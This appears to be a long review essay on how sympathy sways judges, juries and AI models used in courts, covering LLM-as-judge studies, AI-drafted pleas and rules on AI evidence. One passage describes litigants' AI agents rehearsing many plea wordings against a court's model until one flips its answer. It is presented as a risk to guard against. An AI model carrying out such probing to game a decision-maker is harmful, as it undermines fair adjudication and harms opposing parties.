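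Liu also varied the prestige of the parties. In a discrimination case, the models made a prestigious company pay about 1.6 to 3.1 times as much as an ordinary one, compared with three times as much in the human benchmark. Part of the gap could be lawful if the models assumed that the prestigious company's employees had lost higher salaries. For embezzlement, DeepSeek V3.1 gave a doctor about a year longer in prison than a receptionist, but the differences for the other models that answered were small and inconsistent. Each result averages only about ten answers, and these varied widely, with Gemini 2.5 Flash's awards in the discrimination case ranging from $20 million to $325 million.

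*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), a study of 123 retired judges, gives a more favourable picture of AI sentencing. It reports that in two fictional cases of rape and violence, sentences from GPT, Gemini and Claude varied less than the judges' sentences and were closer to the judges' average. The paper presents this closeness as a sign of accuracy. But if the judges' sentences follow a bell curve, they are on average about 0.8 standard deviations from the mean, so a model whose sentences were always half a standard deviation too high would still be closer. And if most judges pitied the same victim, their average would reflect that pity.

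Newer models are not clearly less biased in general. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) ran twelve bias tests on models used to judge text, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Sonnet 5.5. The median 2026 model changed 9.7 verdicts per 100 beyond what chance would explain, compared with 8.7 for the much older GPT-4o. The tests used general judging tasks rather than court cases, so the findings don't contradict GPT-5's legal results. But they are a reason not to assume that resistance to sympathy improves with each new model.

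### Why appeals and sentencing may differ

The war-crimes appeal concerned a question of law, and the model had a statute, a precedent and two sets of arguments to work from. The general's later remorse was irrelevant to that question. Sentencing has no comparable rule to settle the result, and the task includes deciding how much remorse should count.

A model's instructions also affect its decisions. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared three models with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments covering about 50,000 decisions. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the legal rules when told to decide according to justice, whereas people balanced the two. Telling the models to consider sympathy made them somewhat less rigid, but they remained far more rigid than people.

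The type of question asked may explain much of the apparent conflict between the studies. A model that ignores sympathy when asked about a precedent could still respond to it when asked what punishment somebody deserves. But the studies also used different models and cases, so they can't show how much of the difference comes from the type of question. A better test would present the same sympathetic defendant to the same model twice, asking once whether he committed the crime and once how long he should spend in prison.

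Whoever writes the model's instructions has some of the judge's power. Pruss and Allen (2025) similarly argue in *Against AI Jurisprudence* that using models to find the ordinary meaning of legal words doesn't remove the judge's discretion, because somebody still has to make contestable choices about how to find that meaning. A court that tells its model to "follow the law" in a hardship case may have settled how much the hardship counts before anyone reads the file.

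### Moving pleas and AI readers

AI that helps decision-makers will increasingly read pleas written by other AI. The most relevant test is *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026), which gave defendants' statements to models acting as jurors. Remorse led a sizeable minority of the models to respond less severely and made no difference to half. One response from GPT-5-mini, playing a juror, expressed deep compassion "as a mother" for a defendant who had feared for her baby. The simulated jurors had their own backgrounds and political views, which may have encouraged such reactions, so a model reading as a neutral legal assistant might respond less. Still, the study shows that an emotional statement can affect a model's decision.

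An AI reader should be open to persuasion by some arguments. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes legal questions with one right answer, which a competent decision-maker should find whatever the parties argue, from hard questions, where experts disagree and good arguments should make a difference. An AI reader therefore has to respond to the argument in a plea but not to suffering that is irrelevant to the decision, even though the two often appear in the same paragraph.

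A further risk is that litigants could practise on the court's model. Suppose one wording in twenty changes its answer in the litigant's favour. A litigant who files a single version has a 5% chance of benefiting, but one whose AI agent first tries twenty versions on the same model has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of finding one that works, if the attempts are independent. Litigants cannot rehearse pleas this way in front of the actual judge. If many courts used the same model, the successful wording might also work in all of them. This is an inference, not an experimental result, but it is a strong reason to doubt that a model's resistance to ordinary pleas would last once litigants had an incentive to defeat it.

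### How people use AI advice

*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports the largest experiment on judges who use AI, which randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan to three groups. One group got an assistant called JudgeGPT and training in how to use it, another got the assistant with only general training on technology and law, and the third got only the general training. Training in how to use JudgeGPT increased its use fourfold. In a district with a typical share of judges in the first group, courts resolved an estimated 1,848 more cases a year, a rise of 6.3%.

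The judges mostly used JudgeGPT to clarify legal concepts and help with drafting, rather than to check decisions they had already reached. Appeals fell slightly, and the researchers found little change in gender or religious bias in the judges' written language. Neither result shows whether the tool changed the effect of sympathy on decisions. The study suggests that courts can get judges to use an AI tool, but would have to train them to use it to check their decisions.

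*Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials* (Watamura, Liu and Ioku, 2025) reports two experiments that bear on whether people would follow an AI's advice against a sympathetic party. In each, about 1,700 Japanese participants acted as lay judges and chose between prison and a suspended sentence for a killing. In the first experiment, some read about a woman who had killed her violent husband, and others about a woman who had killed her chronically ill husband because she was fed up with him. A human judge recommended one sentence and an AI recommended the other.

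Participants were more lenient when there were mitigating circumstances, but with or without them, they followed the human judge no more than the AI. Watamura and colleagues had expected people to prefer the human judge when a case called for compassion. The result is mildly encouraging for a second reading, since people did not dismiss the AI as too cold to judge such cases. However, it doesn't show that the AI influenced anyone. The two recommendations always conflicted, so the results would have looked the same whether participants gave both a lot of weight or ignored both. A group that received no advice would have settled this.

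### When departing from the rule is a strength

Posner and Saran warn against treating the most law-abiding decision-maker as the best judge. They argue that human judges can depart from a rule when following it would lead to a bad result, and that this apparent weakness may be a strength. Legal realists, who emphasise how much judges rely on morality and policy as well as rules, have long made similar arguments.

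In the car-accident case, for example, human judges often avoided applying Kansas's cap on damages to the injured passenger, while GPT-5 applied it whenever the experiment's reading of the law required. In 2019, after the judges had taken part, the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the cap because it interfered with the right to a jury trial. Given that basis, the ruling doesn't prove that the judges were legally correct. But their reluctance reflected a serious objection to the rule, and a perfectly obedient model would never have raised it.

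Posner and Saran also discuss bail in New York, where the law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would flee. A statistical model by Kleinberg and colleagues predicted this risk well enough that using it could have cut jailing by 41.9% with no rise in crime. The judges did worse partly because many also considered public safety and how serious the crime was. A formalist would say they were disobeying the statute, while a realist might reply that they were preventing results the public would not accept. Better predictions can't resolve this disagreement, because it is about what judges should do.

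This defence of human judges works much better when a judge departs from an unjust rule than when a judge favours a likeable party. A judge who thinks the cap is unfair can refuse to apply it to any injured person, likeable or not. But a judge who favours a general for his remorse, on a legal question that has nothing to do with remorse, does not correct any wider injustice.

Posner and Saran also argue that GPT-4o decided the appeal much as law students had, and that few people would want students as judges. This is a fair objection to replacing judges with AI, but not to having AI give a judge a second reading of the case. A student may be worse than a judge at most of the job but better at ignoring whether the defendant is likeable.

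### Whether a second reading is a safeguard

A second reading by an AI model could reduce the effect of sympathy on rulings. In the forged-visa experiment, judges ruled against the sick girl's father 44% of the time and against the cartel's man 60% of the time. If a model told judges in both cases that the visa counts as forgery, and a quarter of those who disagreed changed their minds, the rates would rise to 58% and 70%, and the gap would shrink from 16 percentage points to 12.

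The gap would shrink just as much if the model's answer were legally wrong, but the second reading would then lead to more bad rulings against both men. A court therefore needs to know that a model is accurate as well as impartial.

The calculation also assumes that judges are equally willing to accept the advice in both cases. If they gave way only 10% of the time when the advice hurt the father, but 40% of the time when it hurt the cartel's man, the rates would be about 50% and 76%. The gap would grow to 26 points because sympathy would affect which advice the judges accepted. Watamura and colleagues found that mitigating circumstances didn't make people favour the human adviser, but this is only indirect evidence against such an effect, and their participants were not professional judges.

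None of these studies tested whether an AI's second reading reduces the effect of sympathy on a human judge. To test this, researchers could give judges a case with either a sympathetic or an unsympathetic party, and show half of each group the model's answer after they had made a provisional decision. Detecting a halving of the 16-point gap would take about 4,800 judges. Detecting a halving of the 34-point gap in the strip-search case would take about 900, fewer than took part in the Pakistani experiment.

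For now, the evidence supports trying out a second reading by an AI model on narrow legal questions where sympathy should play no part, provided the court has tested the model on matched versions of similar cases. It does not support relying on such readings as a safeguard. The argument for them is weakest in sentencing and in judging whether somebody is telling the truth. Models have shown biases of their own in these areas, and a model that ignored a person's circumstances could get the law wrong.

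## Deciding what to admit and what must be disclosed

Judges and the AI models that might advise them do not reliably ignore sympathy, so a court also has to control what reaches the decision-maker. The mildest option is to make a party disclose that it used AI. A court can also require a named person to take responsibility for the material, or require the party to notify the other side and give it a copy. Stricter options are to admit the words without a synthetic face or voice, or to exclude the material altogether.

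In an invented case, Ruth faces eviction over unpaid rent and offers the court a three-minute recording in which a warm AI voice reads a script that a chatbot drafted from her notes. According to the script, she paid May's rent in cash, her son has severe asthma and would have to move away from his hospital, and her landlord drives a sports car. The judge must decide whether she owes the rent and, if she does, may postpone the eviction because of hardship. The cash payment is relevant to the first question, the asthma only to the second, and the car to neither.

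### Disclosing the use of AI

Some American courts already require disclosure. In the federal court for northern Texas, anyone who files a brief written with generative AI must disclose this on the first page. José Arteaga, a magistrate judge in Pennsylvania, also wants filers to name the tool and identify the passages they used it for. The Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), a consultation paper from the body that advises on civil procedure in England and Wales, describes both rules. The rules are mainly meant to prevent errors, especially invented citations. They would reduce distortion only if readers discounted an emotional appeal once they knew an AI had written it.

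Experiments suggest that people mostly don't discount a message when they are told an AI wrote it. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an AI wrote it, some were told that a human expert did, and the rest saw no label. The messages moved people's views by an average of 9.74 percentage points. About 95% of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how far people's views moved.

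Warnings about fake video also seem weak. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026), Clark and Lewandowsky showed people a deepfake, a realistic AI forgery, of somebody confessing to wrongdoing. Many participants who were warned that the video was fake still relied on the confession when they judged guilt, including some who believed the warning. A confession video is closer to a court's problem than a message about college sport, and the result supports the Arizona appeal court's view in *Horcasitas* that no disclaimer could cure the error.

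Labels can also hurt honest people. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) found that the label made participants trust both true and false headlines less. Perhaps a label matters more for a bare claim than for a message whose arguments readers can assess. If so, disclosure might make the judge doubt Ruth's true but unsupported claim that she paid in cash, without making her son's illness any less moving.

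None of these experiments tested a plea to a judge. A good test would also have to measure two effects of a label separately, because the label should make the judge discount the sports car without weakening a sound argument, such as the cash payment.

Disclosure rules also depend on litigants' honesty, because commercial detectors are unreliable for text and AI images may be no easier to detect. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that OpenAI's policy counsel, Shira Anderson, said at a meeting of American rule-makers in October 2026 that she did not believe a scientific method for detecting AI images would exist in the future. If only honest litigants obey a disclosure rule, it could put them at a disadvantage.

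### Witness statements in New South Wales and England

Courts have more reason to restrict AI in evidence than in legal argument, since a witness should report what she remembers in her own words. The Supreme Court of New South Wales's practice note SC Gen 23, which took effect in February 2025, bans the use of generative AI to produce the content of affidavits (sworn written statements), witness statements and character references. It also bans using generative AI to embellish, strengthen, dilute or rephrase a person's evidence. Each document must state that generative AI did not produce its content.

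Character references matter most for sympathy, because people often write them to persuade a judge to think well of a defendant before sentencing. If a chatbot wrote the reference, the judge can learn little from it about how warmly the referee regards the defendant.

In February 2026 the Civil Justice Council proposed a similar no-AI declaration for trial witness statements that lawyers help to prepare. Respondents disagreed about whether witness statements needed extra safeguards (Legal Futures' *Civil and criminal courts put focus on witnesses' use of AI* (2026)). In its final report, published in the autumn, the Council recommends that witnesses and experts declare their use of AI (Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026)). This appears milder than the original proposal, since witnesses could use AI if they declared it. The Council wants the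 rules set out in a new practice direction, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*.

| | New South Wales | Civil Justice Council |
|---|---|---|
| Witness statements | No AI-generated content, and a statement confirming this | Declare any use of AI |
| Character references | Same as witness statements | No specific proposal |
| Legal arguments | AI allowed if the author verifies the citations | AI allowed if a named lawyer takes responsibility |
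| Expert reports | Court's permission needed | Declare any use of AI |
| Status | In force when the Council consulted in early 2026 | Recommendations, which the Council cannot enact itself |

At least one judge has given an instruction in line with the Council's recommendation without waiting for new rules, as *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026) reports.

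There is no good evidence yet that either approach makes testimony more accurate. The Australian ban is clearer, but it stops a witness with poor written English from using a chatbot to rephrase her account, while a lawyer may still help her write it. This difference is defensible if the lawyer keeps to her words and answers to a regulator, but it favours people who can afford a lawyer. The English approach is more flexible but harder to apply. Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements* reports lawyers' concern that even routine preparation and research might count as AI "influencing" the evidence.

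### Naming a person who answers for the words

The Civil Justice Council thought it enough for a named lawyer to take responsibility for legal arguments and most other documents that lawyers prepare. Most respondents agreed. The reasoning is that a lawyer who misleads the court can face penalties whether or not a machine wrote the misleading sentence.

Naming somebody gives the judge a person to question about what a plea leaves out, though it does not make the plea less moving. Unlike Dewald's avatar, Ruth could tell the judge whether a relative near the hospital could take her son in.

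This option imposes very little burden, which is a good reason to adopt it despite the lack of experiments. Its weakness is that people sign things they have not checked, as Jeff Hancock did with his declaration about deepfakes. A self-represented litigant also has no professional licence to lose, and may not be able to tell that a chatbot has misstated the law. The judge might do better to ask her which facts she knows personally than to collect another signature.

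### Giving notice and a copy

If Ruth's landlord gets the recording a week early, he can look for May's payment in his accounts and prepare questions, a chance the defence in *Horcasitas* did not get. Advance notice mainly helps against false or selective facts. It may do less about feelings, since briefs from both sides did not clearly stop sympathy from affecting judges in the war-crimes appeal.

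A recent English case illustrates the value of showing everyone how AI was used. During a rape trial at Lewes Crown Court, it emerged that the only prosecution witness had used AI to prepare a practice cross-examination with suggested answers. The trial judge regarded this as coaching and stopped the case. Legal Futures reports that the Court of Appeal reversed his decision. The witness had recorded their main evidence long before using the AI, and the jury could see the AI documents and hear "a robust direction" about them.

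The court's reasoning makes sense for coaching, because jurors can compare the suggested answers with what the witness says. It works less well for a synthetic voice, because jurors who read the instruction "sound close to tears" will still have heard the voice it produced.

A copy of the finished item may not be enough. The Civil Justice Council warned that AI-prepared statements could mislead unless somebody keeps a record of the original interview. In Ruth's case, the equivalent record is the notes she gave the chatbot, which would show whether it changed "sometimes wheezes" to "severe asthma". But people tell chatbots private things, and the Court of Appeal warned that complainants in sexual cases who use AI could face a more intrusive examination of their online lives. A court could limit the intrusion by asking only for the notes behind disputed claims.

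### Admitting the words without the face or voice

A court could also read Ruth's script and decline to play the recording. Research on gruesome photographs suggests that evidence in a less vivid form can sway jurors less. In *Seeing Red* (2017), the psychologist Jessica Salerno found that gruesome photographs made mock jurors more likely to convict when shown in colour, but not in black and white. The content was otherwise the same, so the effect of colour was probably emotional.

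Other evidence suggests that a transcript may remove only a little of a plea's force. In *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*, Wittenberg and colleagues (2021) compared political videos with written versions of the same messages in experiments with 7,609 Americans. People found the videos more believable, but the videos changed their attitudes only slightly more than the text did. The experiments by Wistrich and colleagues are also consistent with a small effect, since written materials alone swayed the judges.

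Text protects people better against reactions to looks and manner than against reactions to a story. To limit reactions to the story, someone must also remove irrelevant facts. *Blind Justice* (Chohlas-Wood et al., 2021) describes software that hid clues to suspects' race in police reports. An American prosecutor's office used it when deciding whom to charge. The software made race difficult to guess while preserving the rest of the account. Charging rates hardly changed, but the office had shown little sign of racial bias beforehand. The study therefore supports masking as a practical procedure but does not show that it corrects bias.

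Masking is harder when the sensitive fact is relevant to one question but not another. The judge should ignore the asthma when deciding whether Ruth paid, but she needs to know about it when deciding whether to postpone the eviction. She could decide the first question from a file that leaves out the son, and read the rest only if Ruth loses. Someone else would have to prepare the file, which is a lot of work for a short hearing.

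People are poor at detecting lies by sight, so the usual objection to text, that a judge needs to see a witness to know whether she is lying, is weak. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled studies with more than 24,000 participants and found that people correctly told lies from truths only 54% of the time, and did better with lies they could hear than with lies they could only see. *Less Is More?* (Leach et al., 2016) found that observers judged honesty more accurately when women wore a niqab or hijab than when they wore neither.

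A synthetic face provides no such information anyway. But if the judge reads Ruth's words and hears the landlord's charming lawyer in person, the landlord gains an unfair advantage. A court that removes one side's presentation should try to limit the other's, for instance by taking both arguments in writing.

### Excluding the item under Rule 403

Under Rule 403, the dangers that can substantially outweigh an item's probative value include unfair prejudice, confusing the issues, misleading the jury and wasting time. The judge first has to assess how much the item proves.

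One way to measure this is to compare how likely the item would be if the disputed claim were true and if it were false. Suppose 90% of tenants who paid in cash could produce a receipt like Ruth's, but only 5% of those who hadn't paid could. A judge who was 50% sure that she paid should then become

0.90 / (0.90 + 0.05) = 0.95,

or 95% sure. A sob in the synthetic voice is different. The software would add it whether or not she had paid, so the judge should remain 50% sure. A human sob may prove a little, but this one proves nothing about the rent, and any emotional effect it has on that question is pure risk.

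The judge should also consider other ways to prove the same point. In *Old Chief*, a man was charged with possessing a gun as a felon. He offered to admit that he was a felon, but prosecutors wanted the jury to know that he had been convicted of assault. The Supreme Court held that the trial judge should have accepted his admission, because it proved his felon status with less risk of prejudice. The same reasoning favors admitting Ruth's transcript instead of her recording, because the transcript proves everything the recording does.

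For a jury, exclusion is the most effective option, because jurors cannot be swayed by evidence they never encounter. It is also the easiest to overuse. Excluding Ruth's whole plea would remove not only the sob but also any mention of her son's illness, which the judge may lawfully consider. If she has no lawyer to present the facts another way, the court might never learn them.

Rule 403 is weakest where sympathy has the most room to influence decisions. It does not apply at federal sentencings, and agencies seldom have to follow it. In *Gulf States Utilities v. Ecodyne* (1981), a federal appeal court called excluding evidence for unfair prejudice in trials without a jury "a useless procedure", because a judge can disregard improper inferences. The forged-visa experiment gives good reason to doubt that judges can do this, so a different judge or a court officer should screen the evidence,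 although this would take more time and staff.

### Why reliability rules may miss emotional engineering

American rule-makers have concentrated on whether AI evidence is reliable and genuine. The first version of proposed Rule 707, which Law360 reproduced, covered "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert witness, if the same evidence would count as expert testimony coming from a person. This evidence would have had to meet the same reliability tests as human expert testimony. The draft exempted output from "basic scientific instruments".

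Many commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. In May 2026, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, revised the text to cover "a product of artificial intelligence". The party offering it would have to establish that the evidence:

1. will help the judge or jury;
2. is based on sufficient facts or data;
3. is the product of reliable principles and methods; and
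4. reflects a reliable application of them to the case.

An expert would ordinarily have to explain how the system reliably produced the output, though a judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. The party offering the output would also have to give the other side reasonable notice.

Under the draft deepfake rule, 901(c), a party who claims that generative AI fabricated an item would first have to present enough evidence to support a finding of fabrication. The party offering the item would then have to persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic. At present, that party needs only enough evidence for a jury to find the item authentic, and a witness who recognises a voice can often supply that. Such a witness would not usually be enough under the draft, because a good fake could fool her too.

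Neither rule was in force in December 2026. In May, the committee held both back so that it could consult technical experts in the autumn. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that Rule 707 was more than three years from taking effect, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the wider project. Ontario may move faster, because its Civil Rules Committee expected to have the text of its rules on AI evidence and deepfakes in November (Wilbur 2026, *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*).

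The main American argument for waiting is that few courts have faced the problem. Of 931 federal judges who answered a survey in January 2026, only 15 reported that an item had been challenged as a deepfake, according to Brinsa. But judges could report only fakes that somebody noticed and challenged. Brinsa describes a Texas case in which an informant's fabricated recordings led to an innocent person's indictment, although nobody has established that AI produced them. Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) raises a more basic worry, that the rules assume judges and jurors can tell real media from synthetic.

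Even if both rules took effect, they would not cover most sympathetic presentation:

| Item | Rule 707 | Draft Rule 901(c) |
|---|---|---|
| AI face match offered without an expert | Covered | Not covered if the match is a genuine output |
| Forged recording of the landlord threatening Ruth | Not covered | Covered if he can produce evidence of forgery |
| Ruth's plea in an openly synthetic voice | Not covered | Not covered |
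| Real film of her son, edited to sad music | Not covered | Not covered |

Ruth's plea is not an expert opinion, and it is authentic in the legal sense because it is what she says it is. The film of her son is real. Every statement in both could be accurate, and they could still make a judge want to believe that she paid. Rule 403 deals with that danger directly, while the new rules would at most exclude moving evidence that was also false or unreliable.

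Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) summarises a different proposal, which would treat an AI's statements as hearsay. A neighbour could not then testify that ChatGPT had concluded Ruth was telling the truth, unless an exception applied. The proposal would do little to keep out facts that Ruth could herself swear to, however cleverly an AI had arranged them.

### Exceptions for speech, translation and drafting

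A ban on synthetic voices would silence some people. In 2024 Jennifer Wexton, an American congresswoman with a degenerative brain disease, addressed the House of Representatives using an AI version of her former voice. Someone with a similar disability might need the same technology to testify, and American disability law generally requires state courts to provide aids that let disabled people communicate effectively.

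An exception should allow the help a person needs without letting her choose any delivery she likes. If Ruth could not speak after a stroke, she could type her answers and have a device read them aloud. Unlike the Pelkey avatar, she would still choose the words and respond to questions. The court could ask for a steady delivery with no added sobs. It should be slower to object to a copy of her old voice, which is arguably closer than a stock voice to how she would have sounded. The judge should explain the device in neutral terms, since an "AI-generated" label might make jurors trust her less.

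The Civil Justice Council's consultation paper exempted accessibility software, transcription and spelling correction, provided they do not generate substantive content. This exemption is workable for a screen reader but harder to apply to someone with aphasia, a language disorder that can follow a stroke, who may need software to turn fragments into sentences. The court could then keep the fragments and ask the person to confirm each important sentence.

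The Council suggested allowing publicly available machine translation tools if the party names the tool and the other side can check the result. This is a good safeguard because the original words remain available. If a translation makes a hesitant statement sound confident, a second translation would help reveal that.

Drafting help is the most common need and the hardest to regulate. The Council left self-represented litigants out of its consultation, partly to avoid discouraging them from using a tool that might be their only help, though its final report makes recommendations about them (Carolino 2026, *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings*). A reasonable compromise would let them draft arguments with AI but ask them to state disputed facts in their own words, however clumsy.

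### Ruth's recording

If Ruth can speak for herself, the judge has little reason to play the recording. A court officer could ask her to disclose how she made it, confirm the facts she knows personally and send the landlord a transcript. The officer could then remove the line about the sports car. At the hearing, Ruth would testify about the cash payment and answer questions. The judge would consider her son's asthma only if the court found that the rent was unpaid.

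This would take perhaps half an hour of staff time, which a busy housing court may not have. If the court has time for only part of this, it should prioritize the transcript and a chance to question her, because a disclosure label alone would probably leave the recording almost as persuasive as before.

If Ruth cannot attend, for example because she would lose her job, her statement would instead go in as text. The judge would give less weight to what it says about the cash payment because nobody could question her about it. Refusing to consider the statement at all would leave the judge with only the landlord's account, which could distort the result more than the synthetic voice would.

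## Running the hearing and checking the decisions

Judges can't screen out every appeal to sympathy, and they have to admit some of them. If Ruth has not paid her rent, for example, the judge needs to know about her son's asthma before deciding when to evict her. At the hearing, judges must keep such information from influencing questions it isn't relevant to.

Nine safeguards are available, and no study has compared them all. This table ranks them roughly by the amount of evidence that they reduce distortion.

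| Safeguard | Source of evidence | What the evidence suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Specific instructions | Mostly mock jurors | Can reduce an effect but rarely remove it |
| Opposing party's reply | Mock jurors, some judges | Helps most when it casts doubt on the material |
| Jury deliberation | Mock juries | Shrinks some biases and enlarges others |
| Panels | Real appeal judges | Members influence one another; effect on sympathy unknown |
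| Structured criteria | Real judges and officials | Large differences between judges remain |
| Separate decisions on fact and penalty | No direct test | Sensible, if the information is separate too |
| Written reasons | Judges, with no comparison group | Can hide the influence of sympathy |
| Training | Indirect evidence only | Little sign that it helps |
| Appeal | Real cases | Misses influence that left no trace |

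### Instructions to disregard

When jurors hear inadmissible evidence, the judge usually tells them to disregard it. *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) pooled 48 studies with 8,474 participants and found that this instruction does not remove the evidence's effect on verdicts. Jurors may comply more when the judge explains why the evidence is inadmissible. Objecting is also risky, because evidence stands out more if a lawyer challenges it and the judge admits it anyway.

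*Who is Afraid of the Pink Elephant?* (Engel, Golder and Rahal, 2024) gives a better idea of how much effect an instruction can have. In its experiments, 1,432 Americans considered the case of a man accused of stealing $5,200 from his employer's safe. The evidence was evenly balanced, but some participants also heard about an illegally recorded phone call in which he admitted the theft. The conviction rates in this table are derived from the paper's regression results.

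| What participants heard | Convicted |
|---|---|
| No recording | 56% |
| Recording, no instruction | 94% |
| Recording, and an instruction to disregard it | 82% |
| Recording, and an explanation that it violated the man's rights | 83% |
| Recording, and a request to make an effort because ignoring it is hard | about 75% |
| Recording, and a bonus for deciding as people who had not heard it did | about 75% |

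The plain instruction removed about a third of the recording's effect, and the most effective ones removed about half. The differences between the four instructions could be due to chance.

Instructions may work differently on sympathy. A recorded confession is good evidence of guilt, so some participants may have knowingly used it to reach what they thought was the right verdict. Her father's illness gives jurors no such reason to acquit Marta, the delivery driver. But they may not notice that they feel sorry for her, and people can't correct for an influence they are unaware of.

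Telling jurors to disregard information sometimes increases its influence. In the University of Chicago's jury project in the 1950s, mock jurors awarded an average of $33,000 when they heard nothing about the defendant's insurance, $37,000 when somebody mentioned it, and $46,000 when the judge told them to disregard it. *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* (Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara, 2024) describes two common explanations for such results. Trying not to think about something can bring it to mind, especially when people are already concentrating hard. People may also resist a judge who seems to be restricting what they can consider.

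Sandberg and colleagues tested four remedies together, using a case about a bar shooting in which the inadmissible evidence was the defendant's old conviction. Jurors promised to disregard inadmissible evidence and advised future jurors on how to do so. The judge explained that old convictions are less relevant, and the defence lawyer suggested that prosecutors had mentioned this one because their case was weak.

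In an experiment with 624 participants, an ordinary instruction made no detectable difference. The odds of conviction were 1.47 times as high with the instruction alone as with the whole package. This result barely passed the usual statistical threshold, and only because the researchers tested for a difference in one direction. The old conviction had not detectably raised the conviction rate, so the package may have made jurors more cautious about convicting rather than better at ignoring evidence.

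In *Can Jury Instructions Have an Impact on Trial Outcomes?*, Lynch and Shaw (2021) tested a warning that names sympathy. They showed a 70-minute cocaine trial to 623 people, who then deliberated in 120 small juries. Some juries heard a standard warning against prejudice. The others heard a longer one, which listed sympathy among the influences to put aside and explained unconscious bias. Juries convicted 60% of the time after the standard warning and 56% after the longer one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

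Jurors who heard the longer warning did notice it, since they were more likely to call avoiding bias their most important duty. Some used it to steer the discussion back to the evidence, while others used it to attack jurors they disagreed with. But Lynch and Shaw did not vary how sympathetic the defendant was, and they found no overall bias against the Black defendant, so there may have been little bias for the warning to correct.

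Courts need not give up on instructions. In *Evidentiary Instructions and the Jury as Other*, Sklansky (2013) argues that they probably do work, though imperfectly and better in some circumstances than others. The results from Engel and colleagues fit this view, as does the meta-analysis of racial bias by Mitchell and colleagues. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making*, a 2022 review, reports that the meta-analysis found more bias in studies where mock jurors received no judicial instructions.

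Judges who exclude evidence have to follow a similar instruction themselves. In *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?*, Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski found that real judges struggled to do this, though not in every case. *Smart people (like smart lawyers) can come up with very good explanations* (2011), a blog post about the research, describes one case in which they succeeded. Of the judges who had to ignore an illegally obtained statement, 20.7% convicted the defendant, compared with 17.7% of those who never learned of it. The difference was not statistically significant.

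An instruction takes almost no effort to give, so a judge should usually give one, but it should be specific. A general warning against sympathy gives Marta's jurors no reason to disregard her family's situation. The judge could instead tell them that her father's illness is not evidence of what colour the light was.

### The opposing party's reply

An opponent can question why the other side presented its case as it did, which a judge can't do without seeming to take sides. Sandberg and colleagues describe two experiments by Fein and others that tested this on mock jurors. In one, a defence lawyer questioned the prosecutor's motives for introducing inadmissible testimony. This made the jurors suspicious, which brought their conviction rate close to that of jurors who had never heard the testimony.

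That result is better than most instructions have achieved, but it concerned evidence against a defendant rather than a moving story. Ruth's landlord could try something similar by telling the judge that software added the sob to her voice in the recording. But this might also make the judge doubt her true claim that she paid in cash. The landlord would do better to point out specific omissions, such as a relative near the hospital who could take her son in.

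Hearing both sides is not always enough to keep sympathy from swaying a decision. In experiments by Kahhale and colleagues, lay participants who read statements from both victim and defendant gave sentences between the two extremes. But in the war-crimes appeal, reading briefs from both sides did not clearly protect the judges from this influence.

The timing of the reply matters too. Some American courts let jurors in civil trials discuss the evidence before the trial ends. Palo Alto University's *Predeliberation Juror Discussion Leads to Bias in Jury Deliberation* summarises an experiment by Kerr and Jung in which some mock jurors could discuss the case after hearing the plaintiff but before hearing the defence. These discussions biased the verdicts, although earlier research in real courts had generally found the practice harmless. A tribunal can avoid the risk by waiting for the reply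 before it discusses the case or drafts a decision.

In most disability hearings, no opposing party responds to the claimant's case. The judge could ask the questions an opponent would have asked, but none of these studies tested whether doing so makes an official less susceptible to sympathy.

### Jury deliberation

Discussion might help jurors notice that they pity a defendant, or it might spread that pity. In MacCoun's mock car-theft trial, the defendant's looks had no detectable effect until the jurors deliberated. The 87 small juries then convicted the attractive defendant 21% of the time and the unattractive one 39% of the time. Mock juries usually become more lenient as they discuss a close case. MacCoun's juries became more lenient toward the attractive defendant but hardly at all toward the unattractive one.

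In Patry's *Attractive but Guilty* (2008), by contrast, mock jurors who did not deliberate were more likely to convict a plain-looking defendant, while those who deliberated were more likely to convict an attractive one. Deliberation apparently reversed the bias instead of removing it.

Newer findings on deliberation are also mixed. JD Supra, a legal news site, describes a study in which online comments strongly biased individual mock jurors but had no effect after deliberation. In *Juror characteristics on trial* (2023), which used a mock rape trial, jurors' capacity for empathy was related to their verdicts only after they had deliberated. The 2022 review describes one mock murder trial in which deliberation reduced the effect of hostile publicity and another study in which it did not.

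How jurors' votes add up may explain part of this disagreement. *Jury Decision Making* (Devine, Clayton and colleagues, 2001) reviewed 206 studies of deliberating juries, 136 of them with mock juries. According to the review, one of the most widely replicated findings in the field is that the majority on the first ballot nearly always prevails. In a classic study of 225 real trials, it did so more than 90% of the time.

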